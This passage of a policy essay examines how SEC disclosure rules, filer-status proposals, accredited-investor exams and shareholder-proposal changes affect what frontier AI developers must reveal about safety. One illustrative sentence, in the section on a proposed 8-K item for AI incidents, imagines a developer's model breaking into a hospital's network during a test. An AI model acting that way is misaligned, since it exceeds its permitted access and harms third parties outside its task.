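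The proposal addresses a real problem, since the present system has five overlapping categories of company. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* notes that Commissioner Hester Peirce was already complaining about it in 2019. But the SEC could simplify the categories without giving very large new companies a long exemption. CFA Institute's *Investors Should Be Watching More Than Just the SEC's Proposal* (2026) argues that relief designed for small or new companies is harder to justify when it also covers exceptionally large ones for five years.

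Newly listed companies could leave out risk factors and the outside auditor's opinion on their internal controls, publish two years of accounts instead of three, and skip shareholder votes on pay. If the SEC also adopted half-yearly reporting, Anthropic could meet its regular reporting duties with two reports a year, neither containing risk factors, until its annual report for 2031.

Anthropic might well publish more than that, because big investors can complain if the warnings disappear. Atkins relies on this sort of pressure when he says of half-yearly reports, "Let the market decide how often companies report" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Market pressure works better for revenue, which nearly every investor wants to know, than for safety research, which many may not care about.

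The pay proposals could remove a minor source of information about safety. Listed companies currently have to explain how they set the pay of the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executives. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' bonuses to cybersecurity in 2024, and a developer that tied bonuses to AI safety would usually have to describe the goal. The SEC proposes to focus these disclosures on the chief executive and the finance chief, so they might no longer cover a highly paid head of research. Under the lighter duties proposed in May, Anthropic could leave out the explanation of its pay policy.

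### More buyers for private shares

Law360's *SEC Proposes Expanding Private Market Access* reports that the September proposals were aimed at investment funds and their advisers, and that Atkins called the goal "responsible retailization." The SEC is also considering an exam for would-be accredited investors. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, says it would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, cost roughly $100, and be open to anyone aged 18 or over.

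The case for letting people qualify to invest in private companies by passing an exam is about fairness. Private investors made most of the money in SpaceX and Anthropic before the public could buy a share, and the present test admits a rich person who knows nothing about finance while excluding a poorer one who understands it well. An exam is arguably a better test of whether someone can fend for themselves.

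Passing an exam to become an accredited investor would not give anyone access to a private company's balance sheet. The exam would also let private developers take on more shareholders before they must register under Section 12(g), because investors who pass would no longer count toward the limit of 500 non-accredited holders, only toward the overall limit of 2,000. The SEC would be letting more of the public invest in private companies without requiring those companies to disclose more.

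### The lawmakers' letter of October 30

In a letter dated October 30, 2026, a group of lawmakers asked Atkins to withdraw the proposals for public companies. They argued that he had misread the decline in listings. In their view, companies stay private because private money has become so easy to raise, and weaker rules for listed companies will not change that. They pointed to the growth in offerings under Regulation D, from nearly 14,000 that raised $588 billion in 2009 to more than 34,000 that raised nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025.

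Those figures don't explain why private capital grew. The lawmakers also relied on research by the economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa, who linked the fall in listings to a 1996 law that made it easier to raise money privately across state lines and let private funds take more investors. The letter also cited a study by Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu, which found that small companies had come to do better by selling themselves to larger ones. That explanation does little to support either side, because if it is right, listings would stay low whether the SEC loosened the rules for public companies or tightened them for private ones.

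Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, reached a similar view in his comment on the May proposal. He supports simpler categories but finds mixed evidence at best that lower costs will bring more listings. By his count, about 1,386 companies, some of them very large, would no longer have the full disclosure duties they have today. GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion, already meets the full requirements but would move to the lighter regime because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago.

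The SEC can answer that companies with full disclosure duties would still account for 93.5 percent of the market's public float. Georgiev calls this the wrong measure because it assumes investors own the whole market. Someone with savings in Anthropic, for example, learns nothing about the company from Microsoft's annual report.

Applied to frontier developers, Atkins's best argument is that a short annual report from OpenAI would be better than none. That holds if lighter duties would bring OpenAI to market sooner. But the reasons OpenAI and outside reporters have given for its delay include safety, its valuation and weak demand for its shares, and the cost of an auditor's opinion is trivial for a company of its size. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed before the SEC had adopted any of the changes, although they knew what it had proposed. For these companies, the May proposal would probably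 reduce disclosure and lead to few additional listings.

Georgiev also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to excuse so many companies from the rules for public companies. Courts have become more skeptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers without clear authority from Congress, and they could strike down Atkins's cuts as easily as Crenshaw's expansion.

### What an AI disclosure rule might ask for

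Requiring more companies to report would not change what the reports contain. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that Congress created to advise the agency, recommended guidance on AI disclosure. Under that guidance, companies would define what they mean by AI and describe any board oversight of its use. If the effects were material, they would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their customers.

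The committee's recommendation would make companies' statements easier to compare, since two firms that claim to "use AI" can mean different things. But the committee wrote it for ordinary businesses that adopt AI, and a developer could follow it completely without mentioning its safety budget. The SEC must respond to the committee's advice but need not follow it. Atkins told the committee that existing rules based on materiality could handle AI and that he did not want a new requirement for each new technology.

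At least one commentator outside the SEC agrees with it. Jia concludes in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* that the agency is on balance prepared for AI listings, with important qualifications, because its disclosure system has adapted to new industries before.

Strauss and colleagues want to add a mandatory section on AI risk and governance to the 10-K and a mandatory item for material AI incidents to Form 8-K, both modeled on the 2023 cybersecurity rule. Their examples of an incident include a systematic model failure, a major outage and an error that forces a company to compensate many customers. They collected 7,856 AI-related current reports filed between November 2022 and September 2025 and found that nearly all concerned commercial matters, such as contracts and earnings.

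A new 8-K item would be an improvement for investors. It would be less useful to a hospital whose network a developer's model had broken into during a test, because the developer would have to file only if the episode was material to its shareholders.

The SEC can sometimes request more information without a new rule. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026), Strauss and O'Reilly urged it to demand further information from Anthropic in the public interest. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the prospectus did not disclose how much the company earned through each or paid to each. The SEC declared the registration statement effective 15 days after they published. The rule they cited lets the staff ask for supplemental information, but a company does not normally have to include it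 in its public filing, so the SEC could have received an answer without the public seeing it.

### Harms that don't reach the shareholders

*Whose Risks Count?* gives the best evidence so far of what a rule based on materiality misses. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and checked whether each company had warned of that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next regular report. For half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned that type of risk at either point.

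Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of news or to democratic processes. In one 2024 case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not list this type of risk in its risk factors before or afterwards.

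The test was lenient, since a general sentence about inaccurate AI could count as a warning about a specific incident. Companies revised their text to reflect the incident itself in only about 1 percent of cases. But failing to mention a social harm may be lawful, because the law concerns only what matters to investors.

The researchers favor "double materiality", under which a company reports both what could hurt its finances and how it affects other people. The European Union uses this approach for sustainability reports. They also suggest an alternative that would leave US securities law unchanged. If regulators or courts made companies pay for the harm they cause, that harm would become a financial risk, and existing rules would require companies to disclose it when it was material.

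### The limits of the SEC's authority

Both main securities statutes let the SEC require information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors." Supporters of broader disclosure emphasize the words "in the public interest." They have some support from a 1979 federal appeals court decision, which upheld the SEC's refusal to require more environmental disclosure but described the agency's discretion over disclosure as broad.

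Opponents answer that "the public interest" takes its meaning from the purpose of the statute, as the Supreme Court said in 1976 about a similar phrase in energy law. They argue that Congress created the SEC to protect investors and markets, so the agency cannot use its forms to monitor pollution, diversity or dangerous technology. In December 2024, the Fifth Circuit voted nine to eight to strike down the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq rule on the diversity of company boards. The court found that the rule had too little connection to the purposes of the 1934 Act.

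The SEC's climate rule shows how hard it is to extend disclosure duties, even when the argument is about investors. In March 2024 the SEC required listed companies to report material climate risks and, for the larger ones, material greenhouse gas emissions. It defended the disclosures as financial information that investors wanted. Republican-led states and business groups sued, and the SEC suspended the rule the following month. In March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule in court. That September the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again, and no company has ever had to comply with it.

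One part of the climate rule would have been a useful model for safety spending. Companies would have had to report the costs of severe weather in a note to their audited accounts once they reached 1 percent of pre-tax profit. For the hypothetical developer with a pre-tax profit of $3 billion, a similar threshold for safety would be $30 million, so it would have to report its $400 million safety budget. The SEC would have to define safety spending, and developers would fight over the definition because it would determine whether they reported $100 million or $1 billion.

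The constitutional right to free speech also limits what the US government can make companies disclose. In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to make companies report on minerals from the war zone around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An appeals court later held that forcing a company to state that its products had "not been found" to be free of conflict minerals violated that right. A rule requiring a developer to disclose a dollar figure would be easier to defend than one requiring it to describe its own model as unsafe.

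### The precedent of mine safety

Congress can avoid most of the dispute over authority by ordering a disclosure itself. It did so for mines in 2010, three months after the explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine. Reporting companies that operate US mines must now disclose certain safety information whether or not they consider it material. Their periodic reports must list serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths, and they must file an 8-K within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

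The accounting researchers Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. After the requirement took effect, citations, injuries and productivity all fell at the first group relative to the second. The result is surprising because the same information was already on a government website. Disclosing it in financial reports apparently led companies to run their mines more safely but less productively.

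This is the most encouraging evidence for anyone who wants safety information in SEC filings. But the mining rule depends on federal inspectors, who visit mines and record violations under a common set of standards. Nobody inspects frontier developers that way, so a comparable AI rule would rely on them to count their own failures, as Massey did with its injury rate. The mining rule also covers only companies that already report to the SEC, so a similar rule for AI would not cover OpenAI until it lists its shares.

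Moini thinks securities law is the wrong tool for regulating AI safety, even though she wants frontier developers to publish accounts. Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It selects developers by revenue and the computing power used to train a model, so it applies regardless of who owns the company. It does not require a safety budget either, but a legislature could add that requirement to the law without arguing about what investors need.

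### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders have tried to get safety information through ballot proposals, including several at the large technology companies for reports on AI. Under an SEC rule, someone who has held $25,000 of a company's shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer, can put a proposal on the ballot at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they win a majority of the vote.

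| Company and meeting | Subject | Votes in favor | Votes held by founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Risks of AI misinformation | About 21 percent | Very few |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Risks of AI misinformation | About 18 percent | About 51 percent |
| Meta, May 2024 | Risks of AI misinformation | About 17 percent | About 61 percent |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10 percent | About 10 percent |
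| Microsoft, December 2024 | Sources of AI training data | About 36 percent | Very few |

The low totals at Alphabet and Meta are misleading because they include the founders' votes. Assuming every share was voted and the founders all voted against the proposals, more than a third of the other votes at Alphabet and more than two fifths at Meta were in favor. That is higher than the support for the misinformation proposal at Microsoft, where no founder has control. None of these proposals included a request for a safety budget, so the votes are weak evidence of how much investors want one.

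Companies can now keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most company requests to exclude one, so companies can decide for themselves and risk a lawsuit. *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reported in September that the agency now wanted to remove the rules altogether. State law and company bylaws would then largely determine who may make a proposal.

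A reasonable defense of the change is that companies and the other shareholders bear the cost of proposals from people who own a tiny fraction of the stock, and that some proponents are campaigning more about politics than about the business. But the alternative could be very restrictive. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies that opt in limit proposals to shareholders with at least $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the votes.

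Before SpaceX listed, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) warned Atkins that the offering posed significant risks to ordinary investors and gave insiders enormous advantages. Because Musk controls the votes, a proposal for a report on xAI's safety work could pass only if he supported it.

Anthropic's outside shareholders face a similar obstacle. Someone who bought shares in the offering would have to hold about 300 of them until November 2027 to meet the $25,000 test at the offering price. Even then, a proposal for an annual safety budget could win four fifths of the votes the founders don't control and still receive only 40 percent of the total.
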